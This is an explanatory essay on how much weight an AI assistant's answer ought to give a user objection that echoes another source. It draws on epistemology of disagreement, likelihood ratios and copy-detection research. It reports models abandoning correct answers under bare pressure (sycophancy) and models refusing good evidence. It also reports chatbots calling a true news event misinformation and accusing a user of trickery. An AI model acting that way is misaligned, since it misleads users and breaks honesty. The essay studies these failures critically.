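# How much an AI assistant should weigh a user's objection that echoes another source

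## Why the origin of an objection matters

Users often tell an AI assistant that its answer is wrong, sometimes offering a different one. A user may have worked out the objection alone or taken it from another chatbot, a social media post or a web page, which makes it an echoed objection. An objection's evidential weight, meaning how far it should move the assistant's confidence, depends partly on where it came from. Much of the reasoning behind this claim comes from the philosophy of disagreement, which asks what people should do when they learn that someone disagrees with them.

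Suppose a user asks whether a certain ferry carries bicycles. The assistant says it doesn't, and the user replies that it does. The user may have taken a bicycle aboard last week, asked a second chatbot that answered yes, seen a post saying so that cyclists have shared thousands of times, or read it on a touring club's web page that was in the assistant's training data.

The user's words are the same in each case, but their origins differ. The user who took a bicycle aboard has an observation that the assistant lacks, and probably wouldn't object if the crew had turned the bicycle away. The second chatbot may have learned from many of the same texts as the first, and two such systems can show error correlation, a tendency to be wrong on the same questions. The thousands of shares may all come from one cyclist's report. The club's page already influenced what the assistant believed before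 the user objected. Counting it again because a user repeats it would be double counting, which means treating two reports of the same root (the original observation, study or statement) as two pieces of evidence. A relay is a report that passes on a root without adding a new observation.

An objection that repeats another source can still deserve a lot of weight. If the viral post rests on a photograph of the ferry company's current notice, and the assistant has not seen that notice, then a user who repeats the post accurately provides new evidence, which can count in full, but only once. The second chatbot may likewise have looked up this morning's timetable. Overlap with evidence already counted lowers an objection's weight, but many second-hand reports don't overlap with anything the assistant has.

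### Disagreement as evidence

A contradiction can be a reason for doubt even when no argument comes with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) gives the example of one sibling who remembers the childhood piano in the living room and a sister who remembers it in the den. The sister lived in the same house, and her memory and honesty are about as good as her sibling's. Her recollection is a reason for doubt because people in her position are usually right about such things. Her opinion works much like an instrument reading. Kelly's *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* compares two equally reliable thermometers that show 68 and 72 degrees, where neither owner should trust a reading merely because it came from his own thermometer.

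Philosophers usually simplify disagreement by imagining that it is with an epistemic peer, someone about as likely as oneself to be right on the disputed question, but they define the term in different ways. Feldman and Warfield (2010), in *Disagreement*, describe peers as having all the same evidence and being equally good at interpreting it. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, requires only that the two be equally likely to be mistaken if they disagree. A user and an assistant almost never meet the stricter definition because their evidence differs. For example, the assistant has read more ferry timetables than any cyclist but has never been on a ferry. Elga's definition suits them better because it doesn't specify how each formed an opinion.

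The standard example comes from Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other gets $45. Even most philosophers who are reluctant to revise beliefs because of disagreement accept that the first friend should now be hardly more confident, if at all, in $43 than in $45.

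Conciliatory views generalise from that case and hold that someone who learns that a peer disagrees should move towards the peer's opinion, often a long way. The best known is the equal weight view, which gives the peer's judgement the same weight as one's own. Elga defends it with an example in which two people judge a long series of horse races. If each disagreement entitled one of them to be 70% confident of being right, that judge could conclude that the other had made most of the mistakes just by comparing their judgements, without learning who won any race.

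Steadfast views hold that in at least some disagreements with a peer, one may reasonably keep one's original confidence. One ground for this is having read the shared evidence correctly. Kelly argues from this side against the equal weight view, but proposes a moderate position in which both the peer's opinion and the original evidence count. If a friend says each diner owes $450, and that is more than the whole bill, the evidence outweighs the friend's opinion.

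### Numbers without independence

Both camps agree that outside opinions should move a person only so far as they are independent of the opinions that person has already taken into account. Elga, in his chapter in Feldman and Warfield, calls this "completely uncontroversial". He imagines a group whose members always end up agreeing. Hearing that one member disagrees may be a good reason to think again, but hearing that a second does is no further reason, because anyone who knew the group could have predicted it. By the same reasoning, a stubborn friend who restates a view after every reply adds nothing after the first statement, and a user who types "you're wrong" three times counts as making one objection.

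The number of people who share an objection matters when they reached it independently. Elga accepts that the independent assessments of 99 peers should far outweigh one's own, and thinks this is obvious when the question is a sum in arithmetic.

Kelly reaches the same position from the other side, writing that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". Kelly's example is a philosophical dispute in which people who studied at Oxford mostly took one side and people who studied at Harvard mostly took the other, each group having learned its view from its teachers. Someone judging the dispute should give the headcounts much less weight. Kelly adds that the pupils need not be unreliable. A pupil who copies a better reasoner may well be right more often than one who thinks alone, but the pupil's belief is not extra evidence on top of the teacher's. Similarly, when a user repeats an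 excellent source, the objection may be very likely true and still add nothing for an assistant that has already counted that source.

Two opinions can be dependent even if neither was copied from the other. In a footnote, Kelly credits Hartry Field with the observation that two people who are known to respond to given evidence in the same way together supply only one piece of evidence, even if no causal link connects their answers. The same could be true of two chatbots that have never interacted.

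Elga's "completely uncontroversial" has turned out to be slightly too strong. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* illustrates the intuition with a logic exam. Anna, Beth and Chad are about equally good at logic. Anna gives one answer and Beth and Chad give another, but Chad copied his from Beth, so the split doesn't seem to count as two against one. Jennifer Lackey, whose argument Barnett answers, denies that a copied opinion must be worthless. If Chad first checked Beth's working, or at least considered whether she was any good at logic, his agreement is worth something. That seems right, but the main point still holds, because the added weight comes from Chad's check. Alvin Goldman describes the opposite extreme, a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes.

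### What one more report adds

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of getting that evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 20% chance that the ferry takes bicycles, which is odds of 1 to 4. The user then objects, repeating a source that says it does. The source would say this 80% of the time if the ferry takes bicycles and 20% of the time if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. Multiplying the odds by 4 gives 1 to 1, so the assistant should now give the claim a 50% chance. If the ratio were 1, the chance would stay at 20%.

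Suppose a second source also says yes. If it is as good as the first and reached its answer separately, the ratio is 4 again, the odds become 4 to 1, and the assistant should be at 80%. If it copied the first, it was certain to say yes once the first had, whether or not the ferry takes bicycles. The ratio is then 1 ÷ 1 = 1, and the assistant should stay at 50%. An assistant that missed the copying would end up at 80%, which is 30 percentage points too high.

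These cases differ in whether the two opinions are conditionally independent, meaning that once the truth is known, learning one opinion does not change the probability of the other. The definition holds the truth fixed because good sources tend to agree simply by being good. In the example, the chance that the separate second source says yes rises from 32% to 50% after the first says yes, but only because the first report makes it more likely that the ferry takes bicycles. If we already know that the ferry takes them, the separate source has an 80% chance of saying yes whether or not the first has spoken, while the copyist's chance rises from 80% to 100% once the first says yes.

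The same reasoning applies to the touring club's page. If the assistant's initial estimate of 20% already takes full account of that page, an objection that only repeats the page has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should barely change the estimate. It is harder to say whether training fully accounted for the page.

### Yielding too much and too little

Language models have a well-documented tendency to defer to users. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, call it factual sycophancy when a model endorses a claim because the user appears to support it, even though the model would otherwise recognise the claim as false. This definition excludes errors caused by ignorance. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) excludes them too, by considering only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt.

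Researchers have mostly explained sycophancy as a bid for approval. Shapira and colleagues instead describe it as a weighing error, in which the model gives the user's assertion more weight than its evidence warrants. In one test, they told models that only an independent grader would see the answer, and the user's false claim swayed the models about as much as when the user would see it. Approval-seeking alone does not easily explain that result. The weighing error can be described in the same terms as the ferry example, since a sycophantic model behaves as if the likelihood ratio of a bare assertion were much larger than it is.

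An assistant that yields to every objection treats all such ratios as enormous, so users learn nothing from its final answer beyond what they just told it. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenges with no content led models to abandon correct answers but not to correct wrong ones, so yielding to them seems to do only harm. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) describe a model that correctly identified Brendan Canty as a musician, then called him a poet when the user asked whether it was sure. When they challenged four small open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) with a wrong answer and no evidence, the models abandoned correct answers between 17% and 74% of the time, averaged over four sets of questions.

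An assistant that never yields treats every objection as if it carried no evidence (a likelihood ratio of 1). It will keep telling a cyclist who has just brought a bicycle off the ferry that the ferry does not take bicycles. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) calls this failure stubbornness, which means keeping an original answer when the information supplied supports a different one. It scores stubbornness separately from sycophancy, which is sensible because reducing one can increase the other. When Ma and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to resist pressure, its rate of unsupported yielding on a fact-checking dataset fell by 33 points, but its rate of correcting a wrong answer when shown good evidence also fell, by about 50 points.

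The same trade-off appears in much larger models. Shapira and colleagues compared two Anthropic models on a set of questions. The models had first answered half of them wrongly, and in those cases the suggested answer was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, the rate rose by six points to 27% for Opus 5 and by twenty points to 98% for Sonnet 5. A low rate of giving in to users is therefore poor evidence that a model can tell a good objection from a bad one.

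### Two things called independence

Philosophers also use "independence" in a different sense. Christensen's Independence principle concerns how to judge the person who disagrees. When deciding how far someone else's belief should change one's own, one should assess that person's credentials without relying on the reasoning behind one's own belief. The principle is meant to stop an assistant that believes a ferry doesn't take bicycles from concluding that a user who says it does must be wrong and can be ignored. Anyone could use the same reasoning to dismiss any number of experts.

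The kind of independence that Chad lacks concerns whether two opinions share an origin, while Christensen's principle is a rule about which premises one may use. A philosopher can reject the principle and still insist on independence between opinions, as Kelly does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Kelly's case against the principle, in which a person with abundant evidence that the Holocaust happened meets someone who denies it. The principle forbids using that evidence to discount the denier, and Kelly doubts that the person would have enough other grounds to do so. This is a serious objection for an assistant that encounters familiar falsehoods every day. Defenders of the principle can reply that much usually is left, such as the denier's ignorance of the subject, but they need enough to be left in every case.

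Christensen and Kelly could both accept an objection's origin as a reason to discount it. Suppose a user disputes an assistant's answer about whether a ferry carries bicycles. If the user took the claim from a page the assistant has already counted, the assistant can establish that without taking a side in the dispute. Discounting the objection is therefore consistent with Christensen's principle, and Kelly would also treat the shared source as a reason to discount it. If the user was on the ferry last week, however, the objection has independent support, and Christensen's principle bars the assistant from dismissing it by going back over the reasoning that produced its first answer.

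## Choosing a test for whether an objection adds evidence

Philosophers disagree about what makes an opinion dependent, and so about when an opinion like Chad's copied exam answer should count. Alvin Goldman, David Coady, Jennifer Lackey and Zach Barnett have each proposed a test or criticized someone else's. An assistant that applied a bad test would ignore some useful objections or count some worthless ones.

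To compare the tests in the ferry example, suppose the source that moved the assistant from 20% to 50%, with a likelihood ratio of 4, was a chatbot's answer that the assistant found itself. A user, who could be Paula, Vera or Tom, now relies on the same answer to object that the ferry does take bicycles. Paula pasted the answer without reading it. Vera checked it against the ferry company's conditions before sending it. Tom didn't check it, but he trusts this chatbot because of its record over the year he has used it for travel questions.

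The tests below concern only what a user adds after the assistant has counted that answer. If the assistant hadn't counted it, even Paula's message should get the full ratio of 4.

### The guru and his followers

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers whether a layperson choosing between experts who disagree should count the other experts on each side. In one of his examples, a guru has followers who share all his opinions. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, so the layperson can't discount them as ignorant. An earlier model by Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner gives some weight to anyone whose opinion is better than a random guess, so each follower moves the layperson a little closer to the guru's view. Goldman thinks the followers should not move the layperson at all, and he derives this from the likelihood ratio.

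Call the claim H, the guru X and a follower Y. If the layperson learns only that X believes H, the ratio is

P(X believes H, given that H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, given that H is false).

If the layperson learns that both of them believe H, "X and Y believe H" replaces "X believes H" in both places. The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. The ratio for the pair therefore splits into the ratio for X alone, multiplied by

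P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

This second factor contains all the evidence that Y adds. For a slavish follower it is 1, as it was for the source that copied another's ferry report, so the pair provides exactly as much evidence as the guru alone. Adding a hundred more such followers would not change the ratio.

The follower doesn't have to accept everything the guru says for this to happen. Suppose Y adopts only 40% of the guru's opinions, and is as likely to adopt a false one as a true one. The factor is 0.4 ÷ 0.4, which is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Y adds weight only if Y is more likely to share X's belief when it is true than when it is false.

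The layperson needs some reason to think that Y's agreement with X adds evidence, and Goldman describes two. Y may have reached the belief independently of X, as a second eyewitness does. Or Y may have started from X's reasons, thought of objections that X never considered, and found that they failed. Either way, if X made a mistake, Y had a chance of avoiding it. Goldman concludes that a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and less dependent on each other. He would not advise a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, partly because he thinks creationists depend more on their opinion leaders.

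Paula is a non-discriminating reflector, so her objection leaves the assistant's confidence at 50%. Vera took the second of Goldman's routes, so her objection should add some evidence. Tom's objection seems to add no more than Paula's, because he would have repeated the chatbot's answer about this ferry whether it was right or wrong.

### Followers who choose whom to follow

David Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the greater number of experts is often a bad idea. But he rejects the principle Goldman draws from the guru example, that if two people's opinions are wholly dependent, only one of them should count. Coady calls this the non-independence principle and thinks Goldman's proof of it relies on an illegitimate assumption.

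Alves and Posselt set out the argument in detail in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*. As they explain it, the argument assumes that H is no more probable given the beliefs of both guru and follower than given the guru's belief alone. Coady objects that the probabilities in the proof are subjective and measure how far it is rational to believe something on the available evidence. A follower's belief may be evidence about the guru, and if it raises the layperson's estimate of the guru, it also raises the probability of what the guru believes.

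In Coady's example, some apparently sensible people accept a weather forecast because they know that the forecaster has been right before. They know nothing else about tomorrow's weather and would have accepted a mistaken forecast just as readily. Even if they are bad at forecasting, they may be good at judging forecasters, an ability Coady calls meta-expertise. Someone who didn't know whether to trust this forecaster would learn something from these people's trust.

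Tom is a follower of this kind. Suppose the assistant thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be a good one that is right 90% of the time or a mediocre one that is right 70% of the time. The average is 80%, which gives the ratio of 4 that the assistant used earlier. After a year's experience with the chatbot, Tom is 75% likely to rely on it if it is good and 25% likely if it is mediocre. If the ferry takes bicycles, the chance that the chatbot says yes and Tom repeats it is half of (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25), or 0.425. If it doesn't, the chance is half of (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25), or 0.075. The chatbot's own chances of saying yes are 0.8 and 0.2, so Tom would repeat a true yes 0.425 / 0.8 = 53% of the time and a false one 0.075 / 0.2 = 37.5% of the time. The second factor is the ratio of these, about 1.4, so his objection moves the assistant from 50% to 59%, although he never looked at the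 company's rules.

The same calculation suggests the best reply to Coady, because it uses Goldman's formula unchanged. Tom is not a non-discriminating reflector, because his trust is a sign that the chatbot is good, and a good chatbot's yes is more often true. Goldman also doesn't simply assume the equality that Coady rejects, since it follows from the definition of a non-discriminating reflector. Coady has shown that fewer people fit that definition than one might expect, which matters a good deal in practice but doesn't invalidate the proof.

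Alexandra (2014) applies the point to climate science in a review of *What to Believe Now*, where Coady returned to the subject. Even if most climate scientists had taken their view of global warming from a few colleagues, their agreement would still be a strong reason for a layperson to accept that view, because they are well placed to judge which colleagues to believe.

If the assistant already knew that the chatbot was right 90% of the time, Tom's trust would add no evidence, and his factor would be 1. If Tom's sister trusts the chatbot because of the same year of answers, her agreement adds little to his.

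Goldman's second example, alongside the guru, is rumour. He argues that hearing a rumour from a fourth person adds no evidence if all four accepted it uncritically. Coady replies that people usually don't repeat what they find implausible, so a rumour that has travelled far has been accepted by many people, some of them reliable judges, and this is some evidence for it. Dentith (2013), in *Have You Heard?*, goes further, treating rumour as a kind of fact-checking. An office worker who repeats a story about the boss is often inviting a colleague to confirm or deny it.

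Alexandra is less convinced by this than by the argument about experts, because people find a story plausible when it fits their existing beliefs, which may be false. The blood libel against Jews spread widely in medieval Europe among people whose prejudices it suited. Workplace rumours, though, tend to be accurate and to become more so as they circulate, because the people who hear them have a stake in the truth and someone nearby often knows it. Another review of *What to Believe Now*, in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, also concludes that a rumour's weight depends on why people are spreading it.

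That seems right, and it fits Goldman's formula. Repetition adds evidence only where people drop false stories more often than true ones. Whether they do varies by group, as it does for viral posts.

### Lackey's autonomous followers

Lackey's 2013 attack goes further than Coady's. She argues that an epistemic peer whose belief rests entirely on someone else's word can count separately, provided the dependence is autonomous. People depend autonomously on a source when they assess its reliability, watch for contrary evidence and compare its claims with what they already believe. People who depend on it non-autonomously accept whatever it says, as very young children do with their parents.

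Alves and Posselt illustrate this with three food analysts. A person with coeliac disease falls ill after eating a pizza. Catarina tests a sample and finds gluten, while Daniel finds none. Abigail tests nothing, but she knows Catarina's work and the result fits what she knows about food, so she sides with Catarina. On Lackey's view this is two against one, because Abigail's knowledge might have stopped her from agreeing and because she takes some responsibility for the result by asserting it.

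By this test Vera and Tom both count, and Paula doesn't. Lackey agrees with Goldman about people like Paula, but her reason is that they don't form their beliefs rationally and so aren't peers. She therefore needs no special rule about dependent opinions.

Barnett points out that this explanation works only if peers are equally likely to be rational. If peers are instead equally likely to be right, which is closer to Elga's definition, then Paula is a peer of the chatbot she copies, since she is right exactly when it is. In that case, her irrationality can't be the reason for ignoring her, and the obvious remaining reason is that she copied.

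Barnett's chicken-sexing case is a stronger objection, because everyone in it is rational. Two methods of telling a chicken's sex are each right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. Dawn goes by head movements, while millions of other people go by the bird's strut. When a chicken walks past, Dawn judges it female and the millions judge it male. Barnett thinks an onlooker who knows all this should be 50% confident that it is male. If Dawn weren't there, the onlooker should be 90% confident after hearing from one person who watched the strut, and still 90% confident after hearing from a million. This holds even if each of them discovered the method alone. Similarly, if a thousand careful people ask a chatbot a question that it always answers the same way, their thousand reports are no more evidence than one.

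Whether autonomy makes expert agreement more reliable depends on what is held equal, as a more recent exchange shows. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, counts experts as autonomous to the extent that they don't simply take each other's word, although they may be persuaded by each other's evidence. He offers a proof that agreement among more autonomous experts is a better guide to the truth, other things being equal. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, objects to Dellsén's assumption that more and less autonomous experts are equally likely to agree on a hypothesis when it is true. Experts who influence each other agree more often overall, so under this assumption all of their extra agreement is on false hypotheses. If both groups are instead equally likely to agree on a false hypothesis, the extra agreement is on true ones and the result reverses.

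Wright still thinks autonomy is valuable, because it lets a group use more of its members' viewpoints to criticise a hypothesis, but this only helps if those viewpoints differ. Wright says ten identical experts who decide separately are more like one person checking the same evidence ten times. For the same reason, Vera's check would be worth less if the chatbot had taken its answer from the page she consulted and misunderstood it in the same way she would.

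### Could anyone have predicted the agreement?

Barnett instead defines dependence by how predictable a belief is, rather than by its history. Belief A is completely dependent on belief B if someone who learned of B could be certain that A would follow, setting aside what the person who holds A actually concluded. By this definition, the beliefs of the people who watched the strut are completely dependent, and so is Chad's belief when he copies Beth blindly.

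The account also distinguishes cases that Lackey's test treats alike. Suppose Chad always double-checks the answers he steals but never changes one. His checking looks critical, but anyone who knew his habits could predict his answer from Beth's, so his agreement adds no evidence. If he sometimes finds a mistake and corrects it, his agreement is no longer certain and does add some.

Barnett doesn't calculate how much, but his figures are enough to do so. Beth is right 5/6 of the time, so on a question with two possible answers, her answer alone justifies about 83% confidence. Chad has a 50% chance of catching a mistake when there is one. If he never changes a right answer, they agree on the right answer 5/6 of the time and on a wrong one 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12 of the time. When they agree, the chance that they are right is therefore 5/6 ÷ (5/6 + 1/12) = 10/11, or about 91%. Had Chad worked separately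 and been as good as Beth, their agreement would have justified about 96% confidence.

Goldman's formula gives the same result. Multiplying Beth's ratio of 5 by Chad's factor of 2 (1 ÷ 0.5) gives odds of 10 to 1, or a probability of 10/11. If Vera is as good a checker as Chad, her factor is also 2, and her objection raises the assistant's probability from 50% to 67%.

This result depends on the assumption that Chad never rejects Beth's right answers. If he wrongly rejected a fifth of them, his factor would be 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6, and their agreement would justify 89% confidence. If he rejected half of her right answers and half of her wrong ones, he would be a non-discriminating reflector, and confidence would stay at 83% however long he spent checking. A user who often disputes chatbots' answers is therefore not necessarily a good checker.

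Tom's case resembles one in which Chad copies Beth's answer without checking it, but only after deciding whether she is reliable. According to Barnett, whether Chad's agreement adds evidence depends on whether others already know what he decided. If they don't, his agreement is some reason to trust Beth's answer, because it shows that he judged her reliable. If they already knew that he trusted her, his copying adds nothing, because they would have had the same reason to trust her answer if he had missed the exam. So if Tom told the assistant at the start that he relies on this chatbot, and the assistant took that into account, his later objection adds nothing.

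The assistant has to judge predictability against everything it has already counted, not just one source. In another of Barnett's cases, Dawn polls three friends who work separately and adopts the majority answer. If each friend is right 5/6 of the time, Dawn is right about 93% of the time, more often than any one of them. No single friend's answer is enough to predict hers with certainty, but all three together are, so her answer adds no evidence for someone who has already heard theirs.

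Noisy copying causes more trouble for Barnett's definition. Chad rolls a die and gives the opposite of Beth's answer if it lands on six, but otherwise copies her. Nobody could predict his answer with certainty, and he is right about 72% of the time, so he is neither completely dependent nor unreliable. But his answer is worthless to anyone who knows Beth's, because they can learn from it only whether the die landed on six. Barnett says that Chad's opinion combines two defects: part of it is already known and the rest is irrelevant. That is a fair description, but we can apply Goldman's test without it. Chad agrees with Beth 5/6 of the time whether she is right or wrong, so the factor is 1.

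Barnett notes, however, that someone who has heard only Chad's answer can still learn from Beth's, just as seeing an original document can help after seeing a photocopy. So if a user garbles a chatbot's answer, the assistant may learn something from reading the original.

Dependence can even make agreement more valuable. Barnett imagines Beth and Chad as contrarians who are each right 5/6 of the time but disagree as often as that allows. They are both right on 2/3 of questions and split on the rest, so when they agree, they are always right. In a milder and more likely case, two people have complementary skills and rarely go wrong on the same questions. If a keen cyclist tends to know exactly the things this chatbot gets wrong, the assistant should give the cyclist's agreement with the chatbot more weight than a comparable stranger's.

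Barnett adds that these judgements apply to particular opinions, not to people. Chad might copy Beth whenever she says she is 90% sure, and work the problem out himself whenever she is less sure. His agreement then adds evidence only on the questions where she was less sure. If Vera checks the chatbot only when it hedges, and it was emphatic about the ferry, she is no different from Paula on this question.

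### Which test an assistant can use

Goldman's second factor is the best definition of what an objection adds, once X stands for everything the assistant has already counted. It gives the right answer about noisy copying, which Barnett's condition of certainty misses, and about the strut-watchers, whom Lackey's test would count separately. It also gives the trusting follower the weight Coady wanted. However, the definition doesn't include a method for finding the factor's value.

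Barnett proposes a test in his discussion of a case where Beth's argument persuades Chad. An onlooker should estimate how likely Chad was to be persuaded if the argument was good, and how likely if it was bad. The onlooker may use facts about the two of them, such as Beth's charisma, but not the fact that Chad agreed. If Beth would have persuaded Chad whether her argument was good or bad, his agreement adds little evidence.

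An assistant can estimate how likely this user would be to send this objection if the chatbot's answer were correct, and how likely if it were wrong. The two estimates are the same for Paula, but the second should be lower for Vera, by an amount that depends on whether the company's conditions would have exposed the mistake. A user persuaded by the chatbot's fluent explanation may be closer to Paula than to Vera, because a chatbot can also explain a wrong answer fluently.

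An assistant has already given an answer, unlike Goldman's layperson, who has no opinion on the disputed question, and Barnett's onlookers, who haven't tried the logic problem themselves. It can still make the two estimates. For each one it supposes a different answer is true, so it doesn't need to rely on its original reasoning and therefore complies with Christensen's Independence principle.

The autonomy test is harder for an assistant to use because it depends on the user's thinking, which the assistant usually can't see. A ratio can account for that uncertainty. Suppose the assistant thinks an objection is equally likely to come from someone like Paula or someone like Vera. Both would repeat a correct answer. Paula would certainly repeat a wrong one and Vera would do so half the time, which averages 75%. The factor is 1 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.3, so the assistant should move from 50% to 57%.

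John Pollock suggested a more generous default to Goldman. Without evidence to the contrary, one may assume that people's opinions are independent once the truth is fixed, and add up the testimony on each side. But an assistant often has such evidence, for example when an objection repeats the chatbot's wording. Even when it doesn't, people can paste an answer so easily that the assistant has some reason to doubt that a user who agrees with a chatbot reached the same view separately. A short question about how the user knows could move the assistant's estimate from 57% to 67% if the user is Vera, or back to 50% if the user is Paula.

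## Finding out where an objection came from

Paula, who pasted a chatbot's answer unread, and Vera, who checked it first, could send the assistant the same message. The assistant has to work out whether the user is relaying an objection, and where it originated, using only the message, the rest of the conversation and perhaps a search tool.

### Signs in the message

The most useful sign of where an objection came from is a named source. If a user writes that bicycles are allowed according to the ferry company's website, the assistant can tell that the user is repeating a claim and where to check it. An assistant that can open the page should do so, because the user may have misread it or seen last year's version.

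Language models respond to named sources, though not very discerningly. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, gave 18 open-weight models false statements in 19 kinds of phrasing, then asked yes-or-no questions to see whether the models had accepted them. Sensibly, appeals to an authority such as the World Factbook were among the most persuasive phrasings, and reports of what someone's brother believes were among the least. But talking to the model like a small child ("Okay sweetie") was also among the most persuasive, although it gives no information about where a claim came from.

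A neatly bulleted paragraph in a chatty message was almost certainly pasted from somewhere else, even if the assistant can't tell where. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) suggests that when two sources overlap, the copier is probably the one whose shared material differs in quality from the rest of its material. The same contrast can appear within one message. A user who is vague about luggage rules in general but quotes one clause word for word has probably copied it. That user may still have firsthand experience of the trip, so the assistant should judge each claim in the message separately.

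An unusual phrase in a user's objection that also appears in a viral post or another chatbot's answer is evidence that the objection came from that text. This evidence is lost if the user rewords the source, and stock phrases such as "foot passengers" never provide it.

A distinctive error remains when a user rewords a claim, so it can help identify the source. If a chatbot puts the ticket office on the wrong quay and the user does too, the user probably got it from the chatbot. A shared error ranks below shared wording as evidence only because the assistant has to know from something other than the disputed answer that the claim is wrong.

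A bare denial ("No, that's wrong") gives the least evidence of where an objection came from, because it contains nothing to compare with other texts, but the rest of the conversation may help. Berti-Equille and colleagues describe a film reviewer who always gives the opposite of another reviewer's rating, which adds no information for anyone who has seen the other rating. A user who has denied each of the assistant's last ten answers may likewise just be reversing what the assistant says.

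Words such as "I saw" or "apparently" also indicate where a claim came from. *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (2026) explains that, in traditional descriptions of Turkish, one past-tense ending goes with direct evidence and another with things the speaker inferred or heard from others. Models pick up such cues to some extent. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) presented models with the same new information and changed only "learned" to "someone said". The models' probabilities then moved less, as they should, because hearsay is usually weak evidence. But they also moved more often in the opposite direction from the one the information supported, even though hearsay is rarely evidence against a claim.

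### Asking the user

To find out whether a user is repeating a source or reporting something they saw, the assistant can ask, "Did you see this yourself, or did you read or hear it somewhere?" This wording makes either answer respectable, whereas asking "Where did you read that?" presumes the user is repeating a source. If the user was aboard, the assistant can ask when that was and where the crew put the bicycle, which someone who has only read a post is unlikely to know. If the user read it, the assistant should ask where.

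Even an honest user may be wrong about where an objection came from. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and to write a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot's help. A week later, participants were asked which ideas and sentences were their own. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and the participant had written the sentence, the odds of attributing the idea correctly were 95% lower than when the participant had done both. Participants also overestimated their accuracy. A user who says "I just know" may therefore have learned the claim from a chatbot and forgotten, though people presumably remember their own experiences better than ideas from an exercise like this.

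### Why shared mistakes reveal copying

Database researchers faced a similar problem when combining data from websites that contradicted each other and copied each other without saying so. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) showed how to detect the copying from the data alone. If two online bookshops list the right author for a book, both may have looked at the cover. If they list the same wrong author, one probably copied the other, because there are many possible wrong names and independent mistakes would rarely match. Teachers use the same reasoning to catch pupils who copy in a multiple-choice quiz.

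A small calculation shows how large the difference is. Suppose a user and a chatbot each mention some detail about the ferry. Anyone who answers independently is wrong 20% of the time, and there are 100 equally likely wrong answers. A copier takes 80% of details from the other party and works out the rest independently. Dong and colleagues used these settings for their bookshop data.

| The user and the chatbot give | Chance if separate | Chance if one copied | Ratio |
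|---|---|---|---|
| the same true detail | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| the same false detail | 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 100 = 0.0004 | 0.160 | about 400 |
| different details | 0.36 | 0.072 | 0.2 |

Suppose the assistant starts out thinking there is a 20% chance of copying, and the two messages agree on five details. If all five details are true, that probability rises to only 38%, but if one is false, it rises above 99%.

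The factor of 400 depends on there being many ways to get a detail wrong. If two people who get it wrong have a 50% chance of making the same mistake, the factor falls to about 8. On a yes-or-no question, which has only one wrong answer, it falls to about 4. So the claim that the ferry takes bicycles reveals little about copying even if it is false, and the assistant should look at the details around it. Popular misconceptions are weak evidence of copying for the same reason. Otherwise, the effect is fairly robust. In an example from *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015), two sources are each right only a fifth of the time, and a shared false value still multiplies the odds of copying by about 49.

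The method helped with real data from 877 bookshops. Taking the most common author list for each book gave the right answer for 71 of 100 books that the researchers checked. Discounting suspected copies raised this to 83, and the best version, which also accounted for the shops' accuracy and for similar spellings, got 89 right.

However, *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that the method cannot detect copying from an accurate source, because there are no mistakes to share. A user who repeats an accurate timetable looks just like one who has taken the ferry for years. The absence of shared errors is therefore weak evidence that an objection is independent.

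It is also hard to know where to start, because finding shared errors requires knowing which answers are wrong, and that requires knowing which sources copied. Dong and colleagues estimate who copied, take a vote that discounts the copies, and then use the result to estimate again. In one of their examples, two of five sources copied from a bad one, and a simple vote got three of five researchers' employers wrong. Their method got four right, and all five when it also estimated each source's accuracy. They warn that the discounting has to begin in the first round, because otherwise a source with many copies can win the first vote, and its copiers then appear to share only true answers.

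### Using the disputed answer against the user

Suppose a user says that a ferry takes bicycles, and the assistant believes it doesn't. The assistant may conclude that the user is wrong, infer that the claim must have come from misinformation, and so give the objection no weight. It would then be using the disputed answer to discredit the person who disputes it, which Christensen's Independence principle forbids.

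Chatbots have attributed true claims to misinformation or trickery. In January 2026, hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. The Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) quotes some of the replies. ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service, both denied that it had happened, and Perplexity added that any such claims "likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". The article argues that such answers may persuade users who are right that someone has manipulated them. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports a milder case. Google's Gemini 3, which had no internet connection and training data that ended in 2024, accused the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy of trickery when he told it the correct year.

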